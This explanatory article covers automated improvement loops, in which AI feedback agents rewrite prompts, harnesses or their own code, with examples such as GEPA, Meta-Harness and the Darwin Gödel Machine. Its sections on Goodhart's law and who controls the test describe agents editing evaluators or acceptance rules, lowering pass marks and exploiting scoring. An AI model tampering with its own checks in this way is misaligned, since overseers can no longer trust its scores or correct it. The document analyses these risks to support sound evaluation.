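# AI feedback agents that modify other AI systems, and the risks of automated improvement loops

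## What a feedback agent is and how an improvement loop works

A feedback agent is an AI system that studies the performance of another AI system, called the target system, and proposes changes to it. The target system might be a chatbot, a program that writes code, a video recommender or a neural network still in training. The changes might be to its instructions, its code, the goal it learns from or the numbers inside its neural network. The feedback agent may be a separate model, or the target system may study itself.

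Engineers have always done this work by hand. They read complaints, guess at the cause, make a change, run tests and decide whether to ship it. Language models can now do each of these jobs to some standard, and researchers have combined them into an improvement loop, which is a repeated cycle of running the system, evaluating it, proposing a change, and keeping or rejecting the change. If no human decides on individual changes, it is a closed loop. Most of the literature is very recent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey from July 2026, counted 318 papers on self-evaluation alone, 82% of them posted in 2026. Its central claim is that every such loop relies on some signal as a substitute for human judgment, and that the loop can get no better than that signal.

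Many target systems are themselves agents, meaning systems that act, observe the results and adjust. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, divides such an agent into a language model and a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools, keeps its memory and runs the cycle of acting and observing. The model and harness together determine the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions. A feedback agent can rewrite the harness in minutes, but changing the model requires training it.

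### One turn of the loop

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a customer-service agent that grants or refuses refunds. The shop allows refunds for 30 days after delivery.

The shop replays 200 stored customer requests through the agent. For each request, the harness saves a trace, which is a record of the agent's steps, tool calls, outputs and errors. An evaluator then scores the results. Evaluators can be tests, a benchmark, another model acting as judge or live user metrics. Here, a script compares each decision with the correct one and finds that the agent got 150 of the 200 right.

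Next the feedback agent reads the traces of the 50 failures. In 24 of them, it finds that the customer-service agent looked up the order date, counted 30 days from that, and refused people whose parcels had arrived late. It proposes adding a line to the prompt that tells the agent to look up the delivery date before refusing. The changed agent then handles the same 200 requests. Twenty old failures now pass, but three requests that used to pass now fail, all of them about downloads, which have no delivery date. This raises the total number of passes from 150 to 167.

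The acceptance rule, which can be a formula or a person's judgment, determines whether a proposed change is kept. A rule based only on the total number of passes would keep this one. The shop's rule also excludes any change that breaks more than 1% of earlier passes. This change breaks 3 out of 150, or 2%, so it is rejected. On the next turn, the feedback agent proposes the same line with an exception for downloads. That version fixes 19 requests and breaks one, for a total of 168 passes, so it is accepted.

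As an update rule, one turn looks like this:

vₜ₊₁ = f(vₜ, τₜ, sₜ)

Here vₜ is the current version, τₜ its traces and sₜ its scores. We can split f into two steps. The feedback agent g produces a candidate, cₜ = g(vₜ, τₜ, sₜ), and the acceptance rule then sets vₜ₊₁ = cₜ if the candidate passes and vₜ₊₁ = vₜ if it fails. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form in which the update can draw on all the earlier versions, so it also covers systems that keep an archive and return to an old branch.

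Zhang (2026), in *AgentDevel*, built a loop of this shape, modeled on software releases. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was the feedback agent. It wrote and ran diagnostic scripts over the traces and produced one candidate per turn. The acceptance rule counted flips, which are tasks that went from fail to pass or from pass to fail. On StableToolBench, a benchmark of tool-calling tasks, the loop ran for 11 turns and kept eight candidates, and the headline score rose from 54.0% to 73.5%. The third turn's candidate fixed 42 tasks, more than any other, but broke 28. The rule rejected it despite the net gain of 14 tasks.

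Zhang tested the strict rule by removing it in a run on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. The final score was slightly higher without the rule, 35.0% against 34.2%, but regressions rose from 18 to 95, and four of the promoted versions exceeded the preset limit. The rule therefore lowered the score by less than a point while mostly preserving the system's existing abilities.

In the same experiment, with the acceptance rule in place, the final agent passed 78.5% of the development tasks but scored 34.2% on the held-out test, whose tasks and results the loop never saw. The two figures may not be fully comparable, because a model critic grades the development tasks that a script can't. Still, a gap that wide looks like overfitting, and an acceptance rule that scores candidates only on development tasks cannot detect it.

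Testing can also mislead because agents vary from run to run, so a candidate can look better by luck. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), gives one remedy, which is to rescore the unchanged version alongside the new one. Tests can also miss changes. In a study the survey cites, a coding agent's ordinary repository tests rejected only 25.3% of revisions that altered its behaviour. Test suites found by automated search rejected 59.9%, but they also wrongly rejected 4.0% of revisions that left behaviour unchanged.

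### Written proposals and numerical rewards

Machine learning used feedback long before feedback agents existed. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's weights (its internal numerical parameters) to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The invented shop's agent would receive an average reward of 0.75. That number doesn't show that delivery dates are the problem, so the algorithm has to try many variations and see which score better. A feedback agent's written proposal gives a suspected cause and a specific edit, which a person can read and disagree with.

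AgentDevel uses both kinds of feedback. For each task, a critic model returns a pass or fail and a short description of the symptom, such as a missing step or an invalid tool argument. Each candidate comes with a statement of which symptoms it should fix, so it is possible to check whether the fixes occurred where the proposal predicted, which a score alone would not show. The hit rate was 0.41 in the rejected third turn and ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 in the accepted turns. When Zhang removed the diagnostic scripts, the number of fixes on WebArena fell from 214 to 150 and the held-out score fell from 34.2% to 31.8%, which is some evidence that the diagnosis helps.

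A diagnosis can also be fluent and wrong. Pu and colleagues cite findings that judgments about individual steps often fail to identify the actions that changed the outcome, and that models can damage correct answers when they act on unreliable judgments of their own work. Improvement loops therefore usually use text to produce a candidate change and a score to decide whether to keep it.

### What a feedback agent can change

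Ren and colleagues separate changes to the harness, which includes the prompts, memory and tools, from changes to the model's weights. Harness changes are typically faster and easier to reverse, while weight changes cost more and affect everything the model does. The table orders changes roughly from the easiest to inspect and undo to the hardest, and takes its examples from the invented refund agent.

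| What changes | Example | How to inspect it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A line about delivery dates | Read the line | Delete the line |
| Memory | A stored note on how an earlier dispute ended | Read the entries, of which there may be thousands | Delete the entry and check what the agent did while it was there |
| Tools | A function that looks up delivery dates | Read and test the function | Remove it and repair whatever calls it |
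| Harness code | A rule that sends refunds above $500 to a person | Review the code, whose effects can spread through the whole program | Restore the earlier code |
| Reward function | Points for closing a case, in place of points for a correct decision | Read it, then train a model to see its effect | Restore it and retrain |
| Network architecture and optimiser | A new type of layer, or a new rule for adjusting weights | Read the code, then pay for a training run | Restore the old design and retrain |
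| Weights | Further training on past refund conversations | Test behaviour, since nobody can simply read the weights | Load a saved copy; removing one habit and keeping the rest is hard |
| The feedback agent itself | A new way of diagnosing failures | Judge the quality of many later proposals | Restore it, then recheck every change it made in the meantime |

A change that is easy to undo can still do harm. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) ranks similar components by risk and puts prompts and routing above memory and skills. The paper is a design proposal with no implementation, so the ranking is a judgment call, but it seems fair because a line in the prompt reaches every conversation the agent has.

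### From a fixed menu to open-ended code

Automated machine learning (AutoML) systems were designing other learning software years before language-model agents. Auto-sklearn, a system from 2015, selects algorithms and their settings within a search procedure that its designers specified. Neural architecture search uses a learned controller to propose network architectures and optimises their performance directly, usually with building blocks that people chose beforehand. The options in these searches are all legitimate models, and none of them can change the test used to score them.

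A feedback agent that writes code can go beyond a fixed list of options and invent new components. Unless something stops it, it can also change how the data loads, when the timer stops, or what the scoring script counts as a pass.

AutoML differs from the most ambitious loops in another respect too, which is that its search rule stays the same however long it runs. Pu and colleagues bring this out with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. In one version the agent adds an instruction to its own prompt to run the tests first. In another it changes the rule that selects past attempts for training, so that later training includes more corrected examples of the mistake. In the most radical version it changes the procedure by which it revises such rules, and uses the new procedure from then on. Their notation makes the loop visible:

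(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

B stands for the choices that govern learning, h for the policy, F for feedback and U for the procedure that revises B. Pu and colleagues use the word "recursive" only when U appears on both sides of the equation, as it does here. But the new U need not be better than the old one. Recursive self-improvement in the full sense also requires each gain to make the system better at producing the next.

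The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument about where this could lead in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which some bibliographies date to 1965 and others to 1966. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make". History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* ends the quotation there, but the fuller version in Vernor Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* includes Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to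 keep it under control. Good (1966) nonetheless opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early.

Good's argument supports continued improvement but doesn't establish how fast it would happen. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a loop can run forever while its progress slows. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a different survey from the July one with the same title, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them, but that no study has yet established reliably accelerating improvement.

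### Who controls the test

Loops also differ in what the feedback agent has permission to touch. Three arrangements cover most cases.

**Human approval.** The agent suggests changes and a person decides whether to make them. EURISKO, an early-1980s program that generated and modified its own problem-solving rules, relied on something similar. According to Ren and colleagues, its practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the outputs and pruned unproductive rules by hand. This approach is limited by the reviewer's time, since a person who approves hundreds of changes a day is no longer reviewing them.

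In a **fixed-evaluator** loop, the agent applies its own changes, and an external test that it cannot alter decides which ones stay. Most well-known systems have this design. *VeriEvolve* (2026) lists FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which evolve programs against automatically computed objectives, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent tested on a coding benchmark. The evaluator must be external as well as fixed. In one experimental condition in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a fixed rule accepts any turn in which the agent edits files and reports a reason for the edit, so the agent can pass without improving anything.

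The agent can also alter the **evaluator or the acceptance rule**. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) supports changing evaluators because fixed criteria leave a loop vulnerable to benchmarks that stop discriminating once scores near the top, to the biases of model judges, and to agents that learn to exploit the scoring. Its loop searches over evaluators as well as agents, but it freezes each evaluator for a period and promotes a new one only after checking it against known correct answers. *Verify by Doing* (2026) lets both the harness that acts and the harness that evaluates change, but keeps the acceptance rules fixed. So the published versions tend to keep some standard that the loop can't change.

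Whether a loop's evaluator is fixed or editable depends on what the agent has write access to. If a coding agent can write to the folder that holds its own tests, its evaluator is editable, even if the design document lists it as fixed.

### Goodhart's law

Nobody can measure "good customer service" directly, so the shop uses a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal, such as the share of cases that close without a complaint. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Marilyn Strathern with the familiar general form of Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A feedback agent trying to improve the shop's metric might discover that granting every refund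 produces very few complaints.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023. As they optimised a system harder against a learned model of human preferences, the proxy score from that model kept rising, while the true score peaked and then fell. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that the "true" score came from another fixed model standing in for human labels, so applying the result to deployed systems requires a further inference.

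The measured score can diverge from the system's true ability even when the agent isn't trying to game the benchmark. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, on a benchmark with a time limit, every accepted update can raise the timed score while reducing the number of tasks the system can solve at all. Over the whole run, the timed score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. With k = 10, for example, the system could start out able to solve 20 tasks, all too slowly to count. Each update makes one task fast enough to beat the limit and breaks another. After ten updates, the timed score has risen from 0 to 10, but the system can solve only 10 of the original 20 tasks. The paper suggests keeping the short limit for speed and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one, which adds little compute.

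Proxies can still be useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will produce a catastrophic outcome unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough, there is always some proxy that improves on present performance. The strength of the loop's optimisation therefore matters as much as the choice of proxy.

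All of that can happen under a fixed evaluator, but there it remains detectable. A fixed evaluator may be wrong, but it is wrong in the same way on every turn. Version 1 and version 40 were scored on the same test, so anyone who distrusts the scores can compare them with results on a held-out test. If the agent can edit the evaluator, a higher score could mean a better system or an easier test, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. The agent no longer needs to find a loophole, because it can lower the pass mark. That would be tampering, a change that raises or corrupts the measured result without improving the system. Edits to the acceptance rule are worse still, because the rule determines which later edits are kept, so one bad edit can allow another.

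*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a way to tell whether a score rose because the system improved or because the grading changed. Developers save the old versions and the old evaluators, then score both old and new versions with both old and new evaluators. Suppose the shop's feedback agent has revised the judge's grading instructions, and the reported pass rate has climbed from 75% to 94%. Under the original instructions, version 1 scores 75% and version 40 scores 74%. Under the new ones, version 1 scores 93% and version 40 scores 94%. Almost all of the gain came from the change in grading. The shop still has to update its judge at times, because the original instructions cover less as new kinds of failure appear. But it can run this comparison only if someone kept the original instructions where the feedback agent could not change them.

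## Rewriting prompts and harness code from execution traces: GEPA and Meta-Harness

GEPA and Meta-Harness both improve a language-model system without changing the model's weights. GEPA rewrites prompts, while Meta-Harness can rewrite the whole harness. In each, a feedback agent reads execution traces and proposes edits, and a fixed evaluator scores them. But a loop that tries many candidates and keeps the highest scorer also favors candidates that scored well by chance, so it is hard to tell how much of the reported gains is real.

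### How GEPA rewrites a prompt

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a prompt optimiser that Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025). It works on systems that call a language model several times, with a separate prompt for each call. One of their test systems answers questions that need two rounds of searching. The prompt for the second search began as a single line asking for a query based on the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA's version runs to hundreds of words, including advice to name the wider region in the query if the question is about that region but the summary gives the population of a small parish.

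The user supplies tasks with known answers, a scoring function and a budget of rollouts. A rollout is one run of the system on one task, including the scoring. GEPA sets aside some of the tasks for validation, uses the rest for feedback, and then repeats five steps:

1. Choose a candidate from the pool, which at first holds only the original system, and choose one of its prompts.
2. Run the candidate on a small batch of feedback tasks. Save the traces, the scores and any text that the evaluator produced along the way, such as compiler errors.
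3. Show all of this to a language model along with the current prompt. The model reflects in words on which instructions helped or hurt, then writes a new prompt.
4. Run the changed system on the same batch, and discard it unless its average score rises.
5. Add a successful candidate to the pool and score it on every validation task.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average on the validation tasks.

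In step 1, GEPA picks at random from the candidates that have the best score so far on at least one validation task, leaving out any that another candidate dominates across the tasks. It favours candidates that lead on more tasks. If candidate A solves tasks 1 to 6 and candidate B solves only 7 and 8, B has a much lower average, but GEPA may still build on it because it solves tasks that A does not. Agrawal and colleagues found that always picking the candidate with the highest average score tends to stall the search, which finds one good idea and then uses its remaining trials failing to refine it. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GEPA's rule led to an average score of 61.3, compared with 54.9 for always picking the leader and 48.8 for the original prompts.

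### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method. Across six benchmarks, Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2 on test questions with its original prompts, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 after GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per benchmark, and GEPA used 1,839 to 7,051. The gap was widest on HotpotQA, whose questions need two searches, with GEPA scoring 62.3 and GRPO 43.3. GRPO scored higher on AIME-2025, a set of 30 competition maths problems, with 38 to GEPA's 32.

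Over full runs, GEPA used between 3 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer counts only the rollouts before the winning prompt appeared. On the instruction-following benchmark IFBench, that prompt appeared after 678 rollouts, but nobody could have known then that it would win, and the full run took 3,593.

Agrawal and colleagues note that recent work with GRPO has used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. The 24,000 in this comparison may be too few to show how well reinforcement learning can eventually perform. The comparison makes a good case for written feedback when few runs are practical, but a weaker one when many are.

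The same loop can make a system worse if the score rewards worse performance. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA found an instruction, padded with trivia about honey and the Nile, that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. Most of the answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of a number.

### From prompts to the whole harness

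*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to the code around the model. Its feedback agent is Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. Each candidate harness is a single Python file, and the agent may change one line or rewrite it all. The agent can't change the target model, and its instructions list other files it must leave alone. Blocking edits in the file system would protect the evaluator from corruption better than such a list does.

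The agent can also read far more than GEPA's reflection model. Lee and colleagues estimate that one evaluation in GEPA yields about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) of feedback, while one in Meta-Harness can yield 10 million. That is too much for a model to read at once, so Meta-Harness stores the code, scores and traces of every earlier candidate in a folder, which the agent searches with ordinary command-line tools. In one run, the agent opened a median of 82 files per turn, split about evenly between code and traces. It can build on any earlier candidate. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 turns.

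An ablation on text classification suggests that the raw traces matter. When the agent had full access, including to the raw traces, the median candidate scored 50.0% on the search tasks. The median was 34.6% when the agent could read only code and scores, and 34.9% when it could also read summaries of the traces.

The log of a run on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, shows how the agent works. The agent's first two candidates combined bug fixes with a new prompt and scored 5.6 and 6.7 points below the starting harness. The agent noticed that both contained the new prompt, and concluded that the prompt's cleanup instructions were making the target system delete things it still needed. It then tried the bug fixes alone, which scored 1.1 points below the starting harness. After six failures, it left the existing logic unchanged and added a step before the model's first turn.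 In this step, the harness checks the working directory, the installed programming languages and the package managers, and puts the results in the prompt. This became the best candidate of the run.

The table compares the harnesses that Meta-Harness found against the strongest competing methods. ACE is a hand-designed system that keeps and revises its own notes. Dense retrieval finds similar solved problems by comparing numerical representations of the text.

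| Test | Meta-Harness | Strongest rival | New tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification, three datasets | 48.6% | 40.9% (ACE) | Yes |
| Text classification, nine other datasets | 73.1% | 70.2% (ACE) | Yes |
| Olympiad maths, average of five models | 38.8% | 38.1% (dense retrieval) | Yes |
| TerminalBench-2, Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.4% | 81.8% (ForgeCode) | No |
| TerminalBench-2, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.6% | 35.5% (Goose) | No |

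The classification results are the most convincing, especially those on the nine datasets that weren't used in the search. In maths, Lee and colleagues emphasise a gain of 4.7 points over using no retrieval, but the gain over dense retrieval is only 0.7 points. They also describe all five maths models as held out, although they used one to select the harness. On TerminalBench-2, they couldn't reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code. Their search started from Terminus-KIRA, a harness that scores 74.7% with Opus 4.6, so the search added 1.7 points.

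### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose a feedback agent writes 80 variants of a harness, and every one of them truly solves 50% of tasks. None of the edits has helped or hurt. An evaluator scores each variant on 100 tasks with independent outcomes, so each score has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points.

About two thirds of the variants will score between 45% and 55%. But the highest of 80 draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.43 standard errors above the mean, so the best variant should score about

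50 + 2.43 × 5 ≈ 62%.

A chart of the best score so far would reach about 58% after ten variants and 62% after eighty. This looks like steady progress, but chance alone is enough to produce the rise. It is an example of Goodhart's law, though the system doesn't have to exploit its metric as it does in the usual examples.

On a held-out test of 100 new tasks, the winner would be expected to score 50%, give or take 5 points, and the 12-point gain disappears. Rerunning the original tasks would also expose lucky runs, but not a harness that had adapted to those tasks.

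In practice, some edits do help. If the variants' true success rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner should score about 64% in the search, while its true rate is only about 54%. A held-out test of 100 tasks can't reliably distinguish 54% from 50%. The test would need about 700 tasks for a gain of that size to be two standard errors above a known baseline of 50%. Real variants share most of their code, which makes the problem milder because they tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so their scores spread less.

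Lee and colleagues used the same 89 TerminalBench-2 tasks to search for a better harness and to score it. With one attempt per task, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a gain of 1.7 points is weak evidence of improvement. They argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split and that human teams tune on it too. They also checked the code for strings copied from specific tasks, which can catch memorised answers but can't rule out a gain due to chance. Stronger evidence is that the new harness gained on seven tasks that need specialised software, such as chess engines or bioinformatics libraries, where a list of installed tools ought to help.

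Noise also affects the agent's diagnoses. With one attempt per task, the difference between two equally good harnesses would have a standard error of about 7 points. The two early failures that the agent blamed on the prompt could have been due to chance, and its explanation about cleanup could be plausible but wrong.

A clearer case in GEPA's results comes from an optional version that merges prompts from different candidates. On IFBench, it lowered Qwen3 8B's test score from 36.9 with the original prompts to 28.2. GEPA returns the candidate with the best validation score, and the original prompts are in the pool, so the merged prompts should have scored at least as well as the originals on validation.

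### Rewriting the harness or just trying again

A search over harnesses gives the target system many attempts at each task, which would raise its chance of success even if the harness stayed the same. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared harness changes with plain retries, allowing five attempts per task in both cases. They used Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), a system similar to Meta-Harness, and turned off the part that imports harness ideas from outside sources. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected edition of the benchmark that Lee and colleagues used. The scores below are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini.

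| Method | No tests available | Tests available, solved in any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original harness | 68.2% | 67.6% (one attempt) |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Harness evolved across all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Harness revised separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The column without tests shows results when the model has to judge its own work. There, evolving a shared harness did slightly worse than making no changes, and GPT-5.4 dropped from 75.3% to 69.7%. With tests, five attempts with an evolving harness solved fewer tasks than five attempts with the original one. A single attempt with the best evolved harness scored 69.7%, only about two points above the starting score.

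A builder could object that this compares different products. Making five attempts costs five times as much on every task, and picking the one that passes requires a test that real users often don't have. Finding a better harness is a one-time expense. Scoring 60 harnesses on 89 tasks takes 5,340 runs, the same number as four extra attempts on each of 1,335 tasks. After more than 1,335 tasks, the harness is cheaper, provided that it works equally well on new tasks.

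Wang and colleagues evolved the harness on 45 tasks, chose a version using 10 more and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4.

That result seriously weakens the claim that the loop discovers generally better harnesses, but doesn't refute it. With 34 test tasks, a gain of a few points could easily go unnoticed, and with 10 validation tasks, a single task changes the score used to choose a version by 10 points. The search had only five rounds and began from a harness with a single tool. Wang and colleagues did not test Meta-Harness, which usually runs for longer and keeps the full history. They also suggest that Terminal-Bench scores may depend little on the harness, since a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that models can solve.

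Wang and colleagues did find large gains in long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. On its 25 public games, letting the agent revise its own harness during play raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 43.3 to 77.5, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote tools to compare successive screens and keep track of routes. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the gains were smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. They attribute these gains to unfamiliar rules, detailed feedback and plenty of room for improvement. But the agents adapted each harness to a single game, so the results don't show whether it would help in others.

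### Which models benefit

The gain from a new harness depends on both the model that writes it and the model that uses it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by testing different pairings of seven models as the feedback agent and six as the target system. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), MCP-Atlas (tool use) and SkillsBench, where the agent can load written procedures called skills. The loop scored each task before learning from it, so studying a task couldn't raise that task's own score.

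The choice of feedback agent made surprisingly little difference. On each benchmark, the best and worst agents were at most 3.1 points apart, and no model was best on every benchmark. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, produced the largest gain on SkillsBench, 3.8 points compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. On one task, these two models wrote skills with the same sequence of steps. The small differences between agents seem at odds with Lee and colleagues' view that their method became practical only with the stronger coding agents of early 2026, but Lin and colleagues' feedback agents edited skills, prompts and memories, which is easier than rewriting a program.

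The choice of target system mattered much more. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points from a starting score of 20.7%, while Opus 4.6 gained 2.6 from 74.2%, where there was less room to improve. The weakest model, Qwen3-32B, gained only 4.4 points despite starting at 3.6%. This may be because it made little use of the guidance available to it. On SkillsBench, it loaded a skill in 25% of runs, compared with 96% for Opus, and followed the loaded guidance 14% of the time, compared with 76%. It also followed the guidance less as runs went on.

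Lin and colleagues conclude that mid-range models benefit most, but this doesn't hold on SkillsBench, where Qwen3-235B gained 1.1 points while Qwen3-32B and Opus 4.6 each gained 5.8. Each of these figures is the best result from three feedback agents, so it has a milder form of the upward bias in the 80-variant example. That bias can't plausibly explain a gain of 19.3 points, but it could account for part of the smaller gains.

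### New tasks, other models and old abilities

A held-out test is the most direct answer to these doubts. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends developing a harness on a separate set of tasks, removing any that overlap with the final test, and freezing the harness before that test begins. It cites an experiment in which unrestricted search achieved the best development score but barely improved results on other benchmarks and more than doubled the tokens used per task.

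Yang, Kong and Jo (2026), in *SelfSearch*, ran two kinds of search with each of two model families, and each time kept the revision that did best out of ten on ten development tasks. On 110 unseen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the four selected revisions gained 0, 0, 0.9 and 4.6 points. On 60 tasks covering eight programming languages, they gained between 1.7 and 6.7 points. The edits probably helped, but the samples are too small to estimate how much.

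Some precautions are weaker than they look. *HERO* (2026) reruns Meta-Harness with the evaluation examples hidden from the search, which is sound. It also keeps the original harness if no candidate beats it, but this gives little protection from noise, because in the 80-variant example some variant would almost certainly beat the original by luck. *Self-Harness* (2026) reports gains on both the development tasks and a held-out set for all nine combinations of model and benchmark. However, its acceptance rule rejects edits that improve one set at the expense of the other, so the held-out tasks help decide which edits survive, and the absence of regressions on them is partly a result of the rule. Selection is still unlikely to explain the largest gain, from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, where agents use apps through their APIs.

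A real gain from a new harness may come from solving tasks that were previously beyond the model, or from more reliably solving tasks it could already solve occasionally. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) runs the original and optimised harnesses repeatedly on the same test tasks and counts how many tasks each solves at least once in k attempts. If the original catches up as k grows, the new harness has mainly added reliability.

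Builders can also try the edited harness with a different model. GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from another company, from 53.0 to 62.0 on test questions. Optimising the prompts for GPT-4.1 Mini directly raised it to 65.2. Yang and colleagues swapped harnesses between GPT and DeepSeek models and found gains in both directions, although the smallest was 1.7 points, or two tasks out of 120. Such transfer is good evidence that an edit doesn't depend on one model's quirks. If the tasks stay the same, though, it can't show whether the edit has overfitted to them.

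Finally, a higher average score can hide the loss of old abilities, which is why AgentDevel counted the tasks that each edit broke. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) adds tools, skills and helper agents in stages and finds that a growing harness causes forgetting. Shah and Kathrotia describe some ways this can happen. Overlapping tool descriptions can lead the model to choose the wrong tool, and a new filter on program output can remove an error message that another new check needs. They recommend changing one module at a time, testing again after combining the changes, and confirming that new code runs during the test. If an edit never runs, any change in the score is due to chance, as it was for the 80 identical variants.

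## A coding agent that edits its own code: the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described it as starting with two pieces of software. A problem solver acts in the world and earns rewards. A proof searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove that each is worth making. The machine carries out a rewrite as soon as it proves a statement of this form:

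u(rewrite now) > u(keep the present code)

Here u is the utility, usually the machine's expected total reward over its remaining lifetime. Keeping the present code includes the option of searching longer for a better rewrite, so the proof must also show that rewriting now has higher utility than continuing to search. Schmidhuber can therefore claim that each accepted rewrite is the best available, given the machine's axioms and resources.

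The main obstacle is the axioms, which have to describe the hardware, the starting program, the rewards and how the environment might respond. Even then, Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof, so the machine will miss some real improvements. If its time is limited, it will also miss any whose proofs take too long to find. For agents built on language models, nobody has axioms from which to prove that a change will help. An engineer might reasonably expect a test-running tool to improve a coding agent, but the effect depends on how the model was trained and on the task.

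The practical alternative is to try a change and measure the result. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) used this approach to have one model design agents for another. GPT-4 read an archive of earlier agents and their scores, described a new design and wrote it in Python. The loop then scored the new agent and added it to the archive. Most designs combined several model calls, for example to draft several answers, criticise them and merge the best. In a run of 25 iterations on small visual puzzles, the best agent combined three ideas that had appeared separately in iterations 5, 11 and 12 without scoring well at first. The discovered agents beat hand-designed ones by 13.6 points on a reading test and 14.4 points on a maths test.

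In this method, known as ADAS after the paper's title, the meta agent that designs and programs the other agents remains GPT-4 with the same instructions throughout the run. The new agents never take over the job of designing the next one, however good they become.

### How one agent produces the next

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gave that job to the agents themselves. It kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself, but replaced the proof with tests on coding benchmarks. The paper appeared as a poster at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference.

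The system starts with one coding agent, a frozen language model with a small Python harness. The harness has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Editing this harness is a coding task, so Zhang and colleagues assume an agent that gets better at fixing other software also gets better at modifying itself.

Each iteration begins by choosing a parent from an archive of earlier agents. If agent i has solved a fraction αᵢ of its tasks and has nᵢ working children, its weight is

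wᵢ = [1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5)))] × [1 / (1 + nᵢ)]

The chance of choosing an agent is its share of the total weight. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to build on the weaker one.

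The appendix shows that a separate model, OpenAI's o1, then diagnoses what needs to change, although the main text says that the parent analyses its own logs. o1 reads the parent's code along with the log, the submitted patch and the test results from a task that the parent failed. It picks one improvement that should help with any software project and describes it in a problem statement written like a GitHub issue. The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, implements the feature in its own code. This creates a new agent, and the parent stays in the archive.

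The first agent's file tool could edit files only by overwriting them completely. One descendant gained a command that replaces a single passage and returns an error if the passage is missing or occurs more than once. Many later agents built on this version. Other edits let agents make several attempts at a task and use another model call to pick the best one.

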